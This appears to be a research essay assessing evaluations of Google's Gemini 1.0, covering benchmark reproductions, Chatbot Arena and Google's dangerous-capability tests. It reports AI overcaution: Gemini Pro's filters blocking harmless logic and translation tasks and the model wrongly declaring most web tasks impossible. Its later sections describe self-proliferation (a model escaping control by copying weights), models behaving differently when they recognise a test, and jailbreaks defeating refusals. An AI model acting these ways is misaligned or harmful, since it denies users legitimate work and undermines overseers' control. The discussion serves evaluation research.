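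Prompts could also mislead the models. When Fu and colleagues asked for five differences between two pictures that had only three, Gemini and GPT-4V each listed five. The hint in the rock, paper, scissors prompt was useful because it was true, but a user who is mistaken about what is in a picture might get a confident answer that fits the mistake.

The gap was much wider on medical images. *Gemini Goes to Med School* (2024) reports that Gemini answered 61.45% of the questions correctly and GPT-4V 88%. Overall, Gemini Pro did worse than GPT-4V in these image tests, by a margin that depends heavily on the task and on how the testers count refusals.

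### Testing video with still frames

Video was harder to test. In *Gemini vs GPT-4V*, Qi, Fang and colleagues (2023) found that the Gemini they used accepted only one image at a time and kept no memory of earlier ones, so they merged several images into one. But Chen's post includes a coin trick in which Gemini uses several pictures from the same conversation. Qi and colleagues could enter video only as a YouTube link. Gemini handled videos with accurate subtitles well but had trouble with simple clips that contained little information, so it may have relied more on the words than on the pictures.

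Lu, Qian and colleagues (2024) ran into the same limit in *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond*. They took 16 evenly spaced frames from each video. For Gemini Pro, they followed Chen's post and stitched the frames into one large image, a four-by-four grid. GPT-4V got the 16 frames as separate images. They chose questions that nobody could answer from a single frame, such as what happened after a person sat down or how many times someone repeated an action.

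Lu and colleagues scored each model by its average rank among the four models, on a scale from 0 (always last) to 100 (always first). VideoChat, an open model trained on video, scored 78.13. Gemini Pro scored 66.67, the open model LLaVA 62.50 and GPT-4V 52.08. The scores are relative, so a model could score well with poor answers if the other models' answers were worse. GPT-4V often ranked lower because it declined to answer. When it did answer, they judged its understanding markedly better than Gemini's.

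They also tried two clips of a game like the cup game in Google's video, without the written help that Chen had given. None of the models could follow it. This suggests that Gemini's success may have depended heavily on the prompt, but doesn't prove it. If a swap happened between two of the 16 frames, no model could have tracked the object, and the failure would be a false negative caused by the test's design.

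Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Mementos*, give a reason to think that stitching frames into a single image held Gemini back. They collected 4,761 image sequences from everyday videos, robot recordings and comics, and asked nine models to describe what happened. GPT-4 extracted the objects and actions from each description, and a program compared them with those in a reference description. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini and GPT-4V the frames both one after another and as a single combined image. With combined images, the two were not much better than open models. With separate frames, GPT-4V was the best model on nearly every measure, and Gemini matched it only on the share of described actions that had really happened.

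The comparison may favour GPT-4V somewhat, because Wang and colleagues used it to draft the reference descriptions for the everyday videos before people corrected them. A more robust finding is that every model was better at naming objects than at describing what the objects did, although Google's video had made following actions look easy.

### Which claims outsiders could check

By early 2024, researchers could properly test Google's claim that Gemini understands images, but only for Pro. Only Google had measured Ultra's narrow lead over GPT-4V on MMMU, the college-level image benchmark. Researchers could partly test video by using sequences of still frames, though the results depended on how they entered the frames.

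None of these studies tested audio. The launch video didn't support Google's claims about audio either, because the model never received the video's speech. Google claimed that Gemini could produce images as well as text, and Chen's post shows it suggesting crochet animals with a picture of each. Chen said the feature would not be ready in the first public version, so outsiders couldn't test it.

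## Independent tests of Gemini Pro through its public interface

Gemini Pro's text abilities were the easiest to test because good benchmarks already existed. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company BerriAI had results by 19 December 2023, six days after Google opened the API. They then revised their study with help from the Gemini team and sent the last questions on 22 December.

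### How the Carnegie Mellon study worked

*An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* compares four models on ten datasets covering exam knowledge, reasoning, school mathematics, programming, translation and tasks on simulated websites. The main comparison was between Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Both cost developers $1 per million tokens of input and $2 per million of output. The other two models were GPT-4 Turbo, which cost at least ten times as much, and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. The researchers couldn't test Ultra because Google hadn't released it.

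The researchers gave every model the same prompts and scored the answers with the same code. They mostly used greedy decoding, with one answer per question. Unlike Google, they published their code and the models' outputs.

In the first version of the study, Pro did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo on every task and much worse than GPT-4 Turbo. Its scores were also well below those Google had reported for the same model in *Gemini*.

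| Benchmark | Google's score for Pro | Carnegie Mellon, first version | Carnegie Mellon, revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.8% | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 75.0% | 65.6% | 67.5% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 67.7% | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5%, majority of 32 answers | 69.7% | 76.4% |

### Why the scores differ from Google's

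The largest gap, ten points on GSM8K, is also the easiest to explain. Google took a majority vote over 32 answers to each problem, while the researchers took one answer. The two scores measure different things, so the gap isn't evidence that either is wrong. The researchers decided against repeated sampling on MMLU because of the cost. Google's API also made it laborious, because each request returned only one answer.

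On HumanEval, Google used a post-trained API model, which is at least the same kind of model that outsiders had. Google's score corresponds to solving 111 of the test's only 164 problems, against 98 in the revised study and 86 in the first version. In the first version, the researchers let the models pick words quite randomly when writing code, and added an instruction about indenting the first line by four spaces. A program with the wrong indentation counted as a failure. The revised study lists a plainer prompt, "Write the following python3 function". If changes like these raised the researchers' result by 12 problems, differences in prompts could plausibly explain the remaining gap of 13 between their result and Google's.

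The gaps on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard are harder to explain, because both sides used the same number of worked examples, five for MMLU and three for BIG-Bench Hard. One possible reason is that Google's MMLU score for Pro, like its score for Ultra, probably comes from the pre-trained model, which outsiders never had. Another is that the researchers took the first character Pro wrote as its answer. If that wasn't one of the four answer letters, they marked the question wrong, even when the right answer came later. The original MMLU procedure avoids this problem because the model doesn't write an answer.

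The spread is even wider, at more than 18 points, when Pro writes out its reasoning. It scored 60.6% on MMLU in the first version of the study, with a single chain of thought per question. Google reported 79.1%, using eight chains of thought and the same routing method as for Ultra.

Whether Pro beat GPT-3.5 depends just as much on the score used for GPT-3.5. Google announced that Pro had outperformed GPT-3.5 on six of eight benchmarks, which matches the technical report, where Pro is behind only on MATH and HellaSwag. But on GSM8K, the report gives Pro a 29-point lead by comparing its score from a majority vote over 32 answers with GPT-3.5's 57.1% from a plain prompt with five examples. When the Carnegie Mellon researchers tested both models the same way, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.6% in the first version of their paper, five points ahead of Pro. On HumanEval, Google listed GPT-3.5 at 48.1%,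 while the researchers measured 65.9%.

Some of this may be because OpenAI improved its model after the older scores came out. But Google ran its own test of GPT-3.5 on BIG-Bench Hard and got 66.6%, while the researchers got 71.0%. Google probably knew more about prompting its own model than OpenAI's. The researchers used standard prompts that weren't designed to favour either company, though such prompts can still suit one model better than another. Their comparison of the two models is more trustworthy than Google's, but Google's scores for Pro may be closer to the best it could do.

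### What changed after Google helped

In the revised version, the researchers thank the Gemini team for "significant help in attempting to reproduce the numbers in their paper". The new scores were still 6.6 to 10.1 points below Google's.

The most important change was to the safety filters. In the first version, the researchers left them on and counted every blocked question as a wrong answer. In the revised version, they switched off the filters that developers could adjust. Pro's scores rose by one to seven points on all four benchmarks in the table. The filters can't be the whole reason, because the biggest gains were in programming and arithmetic, where few questions would trigger a filter.

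Gemini Pro still trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo after Google helped improve the measurement. It scored 65.2% against 67.8% on MMLU and 67.5% against 71.0% on BIG-Bench Hard.

Mistral AI also responded to the paper. Its Arthur Mensch pointed out that the researchers had inadvertently tested an unofficial, third-party version of Mixtral. The paper's first version reported that Pro beat Mixtral on every task, a claim that rested partly on this mistake. Such mistakes are normal in a study done within days. The researchers could correct them because they had published their methods and all the models were still available.

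### Where Pro lost points

On MMLU, Gemini Pro chose option D far more often than the other letters, while the GPT models spread their choices more evenly. The researchers suspect that Google hadn't trained Pro much on multiple-choice questions. The bias lowers a model's score for reasons that have little to do with its knowledge. A tester could reduce the effect by asking each question several times with the options in different orders, but this would cost several times as much.

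In arithmetic, Pro did worse on problems whose answers had more digits, and its accuracy dropped more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Pro's accuracy also fell on longer questions, but it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on the GSM8K problems that needed the longest written reasoning.

Gemini Pro was worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo at keeping track of swapped objects, a task similar to the cup game in Google's launch video. The puzzles, from BIG-Bench Hard, spell out in text a series of swaps between people, and the model has to say who ends up with what. In one, Alice starts with *Ulysses*, Bob with *Frankenstein* and Claire with *Lolita*. Claire and Bob swap, then Bob and Alice, then Claire and Bob again. Pro got the first swap right. After the second, Alice should have had *Lolita*, but Pro gave her *Frankenstein*, which Claire was holding, so it got Bob's final book wrong too. Pro did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at sorting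 words alphabetically and at closing nested brackets in the right order.

In programming, Pro did about as well as the models it was compared with on short programs, but worse on longer ones. Some of its programs ran but did the wrong thing. When asked for code to delete every number that appears more than once in a list, it wrote a program that kept one copy of each.

The web tasks are the most relevant to later tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. WebArena is a set of simulated websites, including shops, forums and maps, where a model has to find information or change something. In the first version of the study, Pro completed 7.1% of the tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo 8.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 15.2%. The prompt for Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned that some tasks might be impossible. Pro declared 80.6% of the tasks impossible and GPT-3.5 Turbo 47.7%, but only 4.4%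 were.

Correctly giving up on an impossible task counts as a success, so a model that gave up on everything would score 4.4%. Slightly more than half of Pro's 7.1% score came from giving up correctly. On the possible tasks, it succeeded 3.5% of the time, compared with 6.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the one-sentence hint in the prompt, Pro's total score fell to 5.2%, but its success rate on the possible tasks rose to 4.8%.

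Pro also tended to stop early. More than half of its attempts took fewer than 10 steps, while most attempts by the GPT models took between 10 and 30. A model that stops too soon may well be able to do more than its score suggests. To find out the most Pro could do, a tester would have to keep it going, for example by removing the hint or telling it to try again.

### How filters distort a score

With the filters on, Pro answered only 28% of the MMLU questions on human sexuality. If blocked questions count as wrong, the highest possible score on that subject is 28%, three points above random guessing, so the score mostly measures the filter. Pro answered 85% of the questions in moral scenarios, another MMLU subject, and more than 95% in most of the others, so the filters had a limited effect on the overall MMLU score.

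The content filters also blocked harmless material. One task in BIG-Bench Hard asks whether a logical argument is valid, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers found that Pro gave no answer to 68.4% of the task's questions. The task is one of 27, so answering all the blocked questions correctly would have raised Pro's overall score on the benchmark by about 2.5 points. The score rose by 1.9 points in the revised version of the paper, though other changes may have contributed.

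Blocked responses hurt translation far more than any other task. The researchers had each model translate 1,012 English sentences into 20 languages, and scored the results from 0 to 100 by how closely their character sequences matched a reference translation. In the revised study, Pro scored 53.3 on the languages it wasn't blocked in and 21.7 on all 20. Switching off the adjustable filters didn't solve the problem.

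Google's service blocked more than half of the answers in 12 of the 20 languages when the prompt contained no worked examples. The table shows some of the scores.

| Translation from English into | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamil (mostly blocked) | 0.0 | 35.1 | 47.7 |
| Irish (mostly blocked) | 0.1 | 46.4 | 55.9 |
| French | 70.2 | 70.9 | 70.7 |
| Ukrainian | 57.2 | 54.4 | 56.5 |
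| Latvian | 58.5 | 54.3 | 57.3 |

Pro beat both OpenAI models in five of the eight languages that weren't mostly blocked. The average of 21.7 understates how well it translated into Latvian, but 53.3 is too generous as a general score because it leaves out the languages where Pro might have struggled. For a user who needed Tamil, the right score was zero, although nobody outside Google can tell how well the model would have translated into it.

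The first version of the study attributes the blocking to Pro's low confidence. A simpler possibility is that Google had limited the service to certain languages, which would fit the near-total blocking in some others. Any such restriction may also have changed during the study. With no examples in the prompt, Pro scored 59.1 on Waray, a language of the Philippines, in the first version and 0.4 in the revised one. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 49.9 both times. Either Google's service changed within days or the researchers changed how they counted blocked sentences.

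Filters matter even more in tests of dangerous capabilities, because dangerous questions are the ones they are meant to block. If a tester counts a blocked answer as a failure, the result is a false negative whenever the model could have answered correctly without the filter. That result is still useful for judging the product as sold, as long as nobody finds a way around the filter.

### Chatbot Arena

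Unlike the benchmarks so far, most conversations with a chatbot don't have right answers. Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in May 2023 by the research organisation LMSYS, measures which answers people prefer. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The visitor learns the models' names only after voting.

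LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains how votes are converted into ratings like those used in chess. LMSYS chooses the ratings that make the full voting record most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each model. A model rated d points above another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64%.

In late January 2024, Google's models appeared on the leaderboard three times. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT finally has competition* reports their ranks, and Synthedia's *Google Bard Gets Gemini Pro in 40 Languages* reports their ratings.

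| Entry | Rank | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 1249 |
| Bard with Gemini Pro | 2 | 1215 |
| Gemini Pro through the developer API | 9 | 1122 |
| Gemini Pro, earlier version | 12 | 1114 |

Bard had overtaken two older versions of GPT-4, which was surprising because the model had just lost to GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten datasets. Oriol Vinyals of the Gemini team welcomed the result and called human evaluation "far superior" to academic tests, whose questions leak into training data. The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model that is on par with GPT-4* (2024) was more cautious because Bard had only about 3,000 votes, compared with up to 30,000 for the GPT-4 models.

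With 3,000 votes, chance alone can easily move a rating by about 12 points in either direction. That casts doubt on a narrow lead over the older GPT-4 models, but not on Bard's 93-point lead over Pro's API version. With a lead that size, voters would be expected to prefer Bard about 63% of the time.

### Does web search explain Bard's lead?

Bard and the API version of Gemini Pro differed in at least three ways. Bard could search the web and the API version couldn't, which looks like an unfair advantage. Jeff Dean said that Bard was running a new model, "Gemini Pro-scale", without explaining what "scale" meant. Google had also tuned Pro for use in Bard, and Synthedia considers this the most likely reason for the gap in their Arena results, since the Arena tests conversation.

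In a later experiment, reported in *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated how much web search helps. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Arena twice, once with search and once without, and paired the two versions only with each other. They hid the citations so that these couldn't sway voters. In 544 contests, the version with search won 143, lost 156 and tied 245, a win rate of 49% if a tie counts as half a win. Search helped on factual questions and may have hurt slightly when users asked the model to edit or process a text.

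If search alone were worth 93 points, the share would have been 63%, and chance can't explain a gap that large from the observed share. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini 2.5 Pro is much stronger than Bard's Pro was, and a weaker model may gain more from looking things up. But LMSYS's ratings from December 2023 also suggest that search adds little. PPLX-70B-Online, a web-connected model from Perplexity, was rated 1080, below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1112. Web search probably explains a small part of Bard's lead, and the newer model and the tuning explain most of it. Only Google could have separated the effects of the model and the tuning, by offering the new model in the API with the old tuning or the old model with the new tuning.

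The tuning may have worked partly by changing the style of answers. Miroyan and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes on models with web search in a separate part of the Arena, and found that people tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. Citations irrelevant to the claim were associated with votes almost as strongly as citations that supported it. When the Carnegie Mellon researchers tested Pro on web tasks, most of its replies were under 100 characters. If its replies in the Arena were as short, it would have lost votes for their length, regardless of their accuracy.

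The votes do carry information about quality. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 240,000 of them and found good agreement with expert raters. In the smaller check by Miroyan and colleagues, three experts agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That level of agreement is reasonable for matters of taste but far too low to establish whether an answer is correct.

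### The criticism of the leaderboard

As the Arena grew more influential, companies had more reason to aim for a high rank. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Their main complaint is that the Arena let a few companies, including Google, test many unreleased variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private variants in the Arena in the month before it released Llama 4.

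Publishing only the best result raises a score in two ways. First, it selects for lucky results. If a company entered 27 equally good variants and each got 3,000 votes, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. This error disappears if only votes cast after the release count. Second, the company learns which variant Arena voters like most. That advantage remains after the release, and it may have little to do with how useful the model is.

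Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data from the Arena and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. The model's win rate on a test set made from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. This is good evidence that a company can train for the Arena, but not proof that Google did.

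Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Google and had its own models in the Arena. They disclose this and say the study grew out of their experience of submitting a model. Their recommendations are mostly sensible regardless of who makes them, especially the ones that the Arena publish every score and limit the number of private variants.

The organisers' policy partly answers the charge that private testing was undisclosed. LMSYS (2024) stated on a page last updated in May 2024, almost a year before the criticism appeared, that companies could test unreleased models under anonymous labels. LMSYS would share the rating privately with the company and then remove the model. It presented this as a service that let the community try models early. It also promised to list only models that the public could use, and to release a fifth of the votes from time to time.

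So private testing was public knowledge, but the policy sets no limit on the number of variants, and a reader would hardly have guessed that one company might enter 27 in a month. The policy also confirms the central problem, that a company could choose not to release a variant if it disliked the private rating. Singh and colleagues are right about this, and LMSYS's openness about the practice doesn't make the published scores less selective.

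Little of this criticism affects Bard's second place, which dates from the first month that Singh and colleagues studied. There is no sign that Google had picked that entry from many private ones. The criticism is a better reason to distrust small leads on the leaderboard in later years, including those of later Gemini models.

### What nobody can rerun

LMSYS warned in December 2023 that companies can change the models behind an API without notice. It had just found that voters rated the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152. The newer model might have been worse, or the voters and their prompts might have changed. LMSYS could check only because OpenAI hadn't yet withdrawn the March version. LMSYS put that version back in the Arena and collected 1,000 new votes, and the model still did well.

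Nobody can do the same for Gemini 1.0, because Google has shut down Pro on both of the services that offered it to developers. On the simpler one, the Gemini API, Google removed Pro Vision on 12 July 2024, seven months after launch, and listed Gemini 1.0 Pro as no longer supported on 18 February 2025, according to its changelog. On Vertex AI, which the Carnegie Mellon researchers used, both models remained available until April 2025.

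Even before then, repeating the study exactly may have been impossible. The researchers had tested a preview without a version number, and the first numbered version of Pro in Google Cloud's list dates from 15 February 2024, about eight weeks after they sent their last question. A different result in March 2024 could therefore have come from a mistake in the study or from a different model.

Anyone can still rescore the answers that the researchers saved, look for errors in the scoring code, or count how often Pro chose D. But it's too late to find out whether shuffling the options would have raised Pro's MMLU score, whether a firmer prompt would have kept it working on the web tasks, or how much of Bard's rating came from search. The image tests of Pro Vision have the same problem.

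## Google's own tests of Gemini 1.0 for dangerous capabilities

Google also tested Gemini 1.0 for dangerous capabilities, including hacking, manipulating people and giving information about weapons. It published the results in an updated version of its technical report, in a table with five rows and no scores. The most reassuring row covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Google concluded that the models were "unlikely to provide CBRN information that would lead to catastrophic harm".

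### What the tests are for

About six months before the Gemini launch, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing models for abilities that could contribute to extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper came from researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. They worried that models pick up abilities in training that their developers neither wanted nor foresaw.

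They separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model might be able to write malicious software but reliably refuse to, or be willing to but lack the skill. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure only what a model can do. The rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or it pursues harmful aims of its own.

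The tests are meant to give early warning. Developers run them on weaker models before training a stronger one, and again at intervals during training. The tasks should range from easy to very hard, because a test that every model fails gives no warning until a model passes it. With this range, a developer can see scores rising towards a dangerous level and still have time to delay or change the training, restrict the release or improve security.

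In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, Shevlane (2023) cautioned that this kind of testing is "not a panacea", partly because some risks depend on social and political forces outside the model. Shevlane and colleagues also listed "overtrust" as a limitation, meaning a developer might release a risky model because it had passed the tests.

An early warning needs less evidence than a claim of safety. A developer that sees a model solve some easy hacking tasks has learned something useful, even if the tests missed other abilities. But to claim that the model isn't dangerous, the developer has to rule out dangerous abilities that the tests could have missed. Google described its tests as an early warning system, but its conclusion about CBRN information is a claim of safety.

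### What Google tested and what it found

| Capability | Models tested | Method | Google's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | API Pro, API Ultra and Gemini Advanced | Hacking challenges with a command line; finding security flaws and security fixes in source code | Both forms of Ultra solved various entry-level challenges; all models struggled with longer ones; accuracy on source code was "notably low" |
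| Persuasion and deception | Pro and Ultra | One-to-one conversations with human participants | Some successes, mixed results overall |
| Self-proliferation | Agents built on Pro and Ultra | Difficult tasks involving gaining resources and self-improvement | Not close to succeeding on most tasks |
| Situational awareness | Pro and Ultra | Chances to reason about and modify the surrounding computer systems | Generally didn't notice the chances without hints |
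| CBRN information | API Ultra and Gemini Advanced for chemicals; "Gemini models" for the rest | 50 adversarial questions in each of three areas; over 360 closed questions on chemicals; multiple-choice questions in the other three areas | Unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm |

Gemini Advanced is the paid chatbot built on Ultra, with its safety filters and other features.

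The hacking tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Google gave the models a Bash shell, where they could type commands, read the results and decide what to try next. Of Google's tests, these are the most informative as an early warning because they show roughly where the models' ability ended. Ultra, at least, could carry out short attacks, but the models had trouble when they had to explore a system and plan over many steps.

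In the source-code tests, the models had to identify functions with security flaws and code changes that fixed them. Google doesn't report the models' accuracy or the score expected from guessing, so readers can't tell whether the models had a weak ability or none.

For persuasion and deception, Google reported only that the models sometimes succeeded in misleading or influencing people. Shevlane and colleagues describe an earlier Google DeepMind project of this kind, a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Google's table contains no human baseline, which makes its results hard to interpret. If human persuaders had succeeded no more often than the models, "mixed" would describe human-level skill. Google didn't conclude that the models lacked the ability.

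Self-proliferation means a model escapes its developer's control and keeps itself running elsewhere. It might copy its weights, earn money, rent computers and operate other AI systems on them. The agents Google tested weren't close to succeeding on most of the tasks, so they may have been close on a few. Failure on most tasks is fairly reassuring because a model needs nearly all of these skills to spread by itself, but it is less so if a person is willing to help with the steps the model can't do.

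Google tested the models' situational awareness by checking whether they would notice and use opportunities to change the computer systems around them when they had an incentive to. They generally didn't, at least without hints. Shevlane and colleagues define situational awareness more broadly, as a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, including whether it is in training, under test or in public use. A model that recognises a test could behave differently during it. Google's result doesn't show whether the models could recognise a test, or what they could do with a hint.

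For biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google asked the models 50 adversarial questions in each area, designed to draw out harmful responses. Experts in each field judged the answers on points such as accuracy and how easily a non-expert could act on them. Google also tested the models' knowledge of the same three areas with multiple-choice questions. For chemical risks, it used more than 360 closed questions, which have fixed correct answers, about the hazards of different substances, and no human raters.

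Google published a fuller account of its dangerous-capability tests in a separate paper in March 2024, which Google DeepMind (2024) mentioned in a post two months later. The table is a short summary, but Google stated its conclusion about the released models there, so it's fair to ask how well the methods it describes support that conclusion.

### When Google published the results

When Google launched Gemini on 6 December 2023, Gemini Pro was already in Bard, but Google had published no results from tests for dangerous capabilities. The version of *Gemini* dated that day mentions only "ongoing testing for dangerous capabilities such as potential biohazards, persuasion, and cybersecurity". Pichai and Hassabis wrote the same day that Google had done new research on "cyber-offense, persuasion and autonomy", but they gave no findings either.

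The updated report came out with Ultra, and Hsiao linked to it in the 8 February 2024 post announcing the release. That post doesn't mention the dangerous-capability tests. The update added the five-row table and much longer sections on Google's attempts to attack its own models and on the outside testers it had invited. Google introduced the table by promising more detail in an "upcoming paper", so it must have written that passage before the March paper appeared.

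People had therefore been using Pro for about two months before they could read its results in these tests. Ultra's subscribers could read its results on the day of its release at the earliest, too late for outsiders to comment before Google decided to release it. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended that developers consider sharing their risk assessments with auditors, outside researchers or the public for comment before a release.

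Google had promised in a footnote to the December report that it would add details "ahead of the general availability of the Gemini Ultra model". It kept this promise only loosely, publishing the update on the day subscribers got Ultra, a week before approved Google Cloud customers did.

Google had also joined other AI companies in making voluntary commitments to the US government, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out. The companies agreed to publish a report for each significant new public release, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to disclose them. But the commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4.

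Pro was clearly weaker than GPT-4, so Google could release it without publishing such results. Ultra was within the scope if, as Google claimed, it beat GPT-4. The limit makes some sense, since a model weaker than those already available adds little danger. But it allowed Google to release the Gemini model with the most outside users without publishing any such results. It is also unclear from the phrase "ongoing testing" whether Google had finished testing Pro when it released it.

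Secrecy about some details, such as questions about biological weapons, is reasonable. Shevlane and colleagues warn that other people could train models on the test questions, and that criminals could copy the techniques testers use to bring out a dangerous ability. These concerns apply much less to summary figures that the table omits, such as how many hacking challenges Ultra attempted and solved, or what share of its answers the experts considered actionable.

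### What the CBRN conclusion rests on

Google's conclusion about CBRN information follows from its tests only if four things are true:

- the questions cover the ways in which the models could help to cause a catastrophe
- the testers got the models to perform close to their best
- the testers used the version of the model that matters
- the grading was sound

If any of these is false, a model could pass the tests and still be dangerous.

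#### Do the questions cover the threat?

Google tested whether the models would give out harmful information, which is only part of the help a person planning an attack might want. Under "weapons acquisition", Shevlane and colleagues also include getting hold of existing weapons, helping to build new ones and contributing to scientific discoveries that make new weapons possible. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might need a model less for facts than for weeks of help working out why an experiment failed. Google's 50 questions could have covered some of this, but nothing in its summary suggests they did.

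Google's conclusion has the weakest support on chemicals, the area its tests cover least, because it lists no adversarial questions there. A closed question about a hazard might ask whether a substance is poisonous when inhaled, the sort of fact found on a safety label. A model could answer every such question correctly without being able to help anyone make a weapon. It could also do badly on them and still give useful instructions for one particular substance.

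The CBRN tests may also have left out images, since Google doesn't mention any in its account of them. Gemini accepts pictures, so a user could photograph laboratory equipment and ask what was wrong with the setup. Google found that safety training on text alone was ineffective against harmful requests that combined text and images, and it had to create separate training data for them. Tests with written questions may therefore not show how Gemini responds to questions with pictures.

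#### Did the testers see the models' best?

Google describes some elicitation in its hacking tests, where the models had a command line. For the CBRN questions, it mentions no tools, repeated attempts or further training. Calling these questions "adversarial" implies that the testers put some effort into the wording, but the word doesn't show how much.

Ultra's MMLU score rose by six points with a different way of questioning it, so a different method would probably also get better answers to questions the model was trained to avoid. Shevlane and colleagues note that, similarly, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking for a chain of thought could significantly improve its results. Even a careful tester can use only the techniques known at the time, and people find better techniques while a released model is still in use.

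#### Did they test the right version?

The chemical tests used two post-trained models, API Ultra and Gemini Advanced. Google identifies the models that answered the 150 adversarial questions only as "Gemini models". If they were also post-trained, some of their answers were probably refusals. An expert would rightly judge a refusal useless to a non-expert, but the refusal wouldn't show that the model lacked the information. Shevlane and colleagues warned that results from the end of development, especially after safety training, probably reveal little about the underlying model.

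The public only ever used the post-trained models, which is a good reason to test those models when the concern is ordinary users. It is a weaker reason when the concern is someone using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals. Google found that simple jailbreaks worked on early versions of the model, including for requests about dangerous substances. It then changed later versions, but when it tested API Ultra with increasingly hostile prompts, a larger share of the attacks still succeeded at the more hostile levels. Those tests covered Google's content rules in general and not CBRN in particular, but given the results, it is hard to rely on refusals as protection against a determined user.

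The refusals would protect even less if someone stole the weights, because a thief could train the model further until it stopped refusing. That risk is one reason the White House commitments include protecting unreleased weights. Google Cloud's tuning service also let customers legally change Pro.

Even the released version may differ from the one tested for dangerous capabilities. Google ran its content-safety tests on every post-trained checkpoint released in a product, but it ran its dangerous-capability tests only on certain checkpoints with greater or new capabilities. This is a sensible use of expensive tests, since a small update is unlikely to create a new danger.

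#### Was the grading sound?

Google's use of experts is the strongest part of the method, because only someone who knows the subject can tell a correct answer about radiological material from a plausible wrong one. The tests were also part of what Google calls assurance evaluations, which a group outside the model's development team runs for governance and review. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes this as "arm's-length" testing, because the developers don't have access to the prompts. The developers therefore couldn't train the model to pass, even by accident, although they and the testers worked for the same company.

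Experts find it harder to judge how much an answer would help a non-expert. They may overlook a gap in the instructions because they would fill it without thinking, or dismiss a fact as obvious when a beginner would need it. Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google, acknowledge more broadly that many tests examine a model in isolation and leave out the human factors that determine whether harm follows. A more direct test would give one group of beginners access to the model and another group only ordinary sources, then compare how well they did on a harmless task requiring similar skills. Google had used human participants in its persuasion tests, but not in its CBRN tests.

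Of the four assumptions, the assumption that the grading was sound has the best support. The assumptions about elicitation and about the version are the weakest, and both fail in the most worrying case, where an attacker tries harder to get an answer than the testers did.

### What a clean result on 50 questions would mean

Google doesn't give the number of hazardous answers in the table. Even if the experts judged none of the 50 answers on biology to be hazardous, that would be too few answers to establish that the model never, or almost never, gives hazardous ones.

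Let p be the true rate of hazardous answers to questions of this kind. The chance that a single answer is harmless is 1 − p, so the chance that 50 independent answers are all harmless is (1 − p)^50. To find the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

So the true rate of hazardous answers could be almost 6%. If it were any higher, the chance of seeing none in 50 questions would be less than 1 in 20. At a rate of 2%, that chance would be 36%.

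Dividing three by the number of answers gives the approximate limit. The table shows how slowly the limit falls as the test gets bigger.

| Answers checked, none of them hazardous | Highest true rate left open at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Google had 150 answers across the three areas, but combining them to get 2% makes sense only if the rate is the same in all three. A model could easily know more about biology, where much of the research is public, than about nuclear weapons.

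If the experts spotted only 80% of the hazardous answers, the upper limit on the true rate after finding none in 50 questions would rise from 5.8% to about 7.3% (5.8% divided by 0.8).

The larger problem is that the limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. The calculation treats the 50 questions as a random sample of similar ones, but attackers instead try different wordings and keep those that work. If one unusual style of prompt gets past the refusals nearly every time, and none of the 50 questions uses it, the test would miss it. Asking 3,000 questions in the same style as the first 50 would lower the limit to 0.1% but still wouldn't test the unusual style.

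A rate of almost 6% would not mean a 6% chance of a catastrophe, because a person who got a hazardous answer would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones, obtain materials and equipment, and carry out difficult work without getting caught. But even a rate of 1% would produce about 100 hazardous answers if people asked 10,000 hostile questions.

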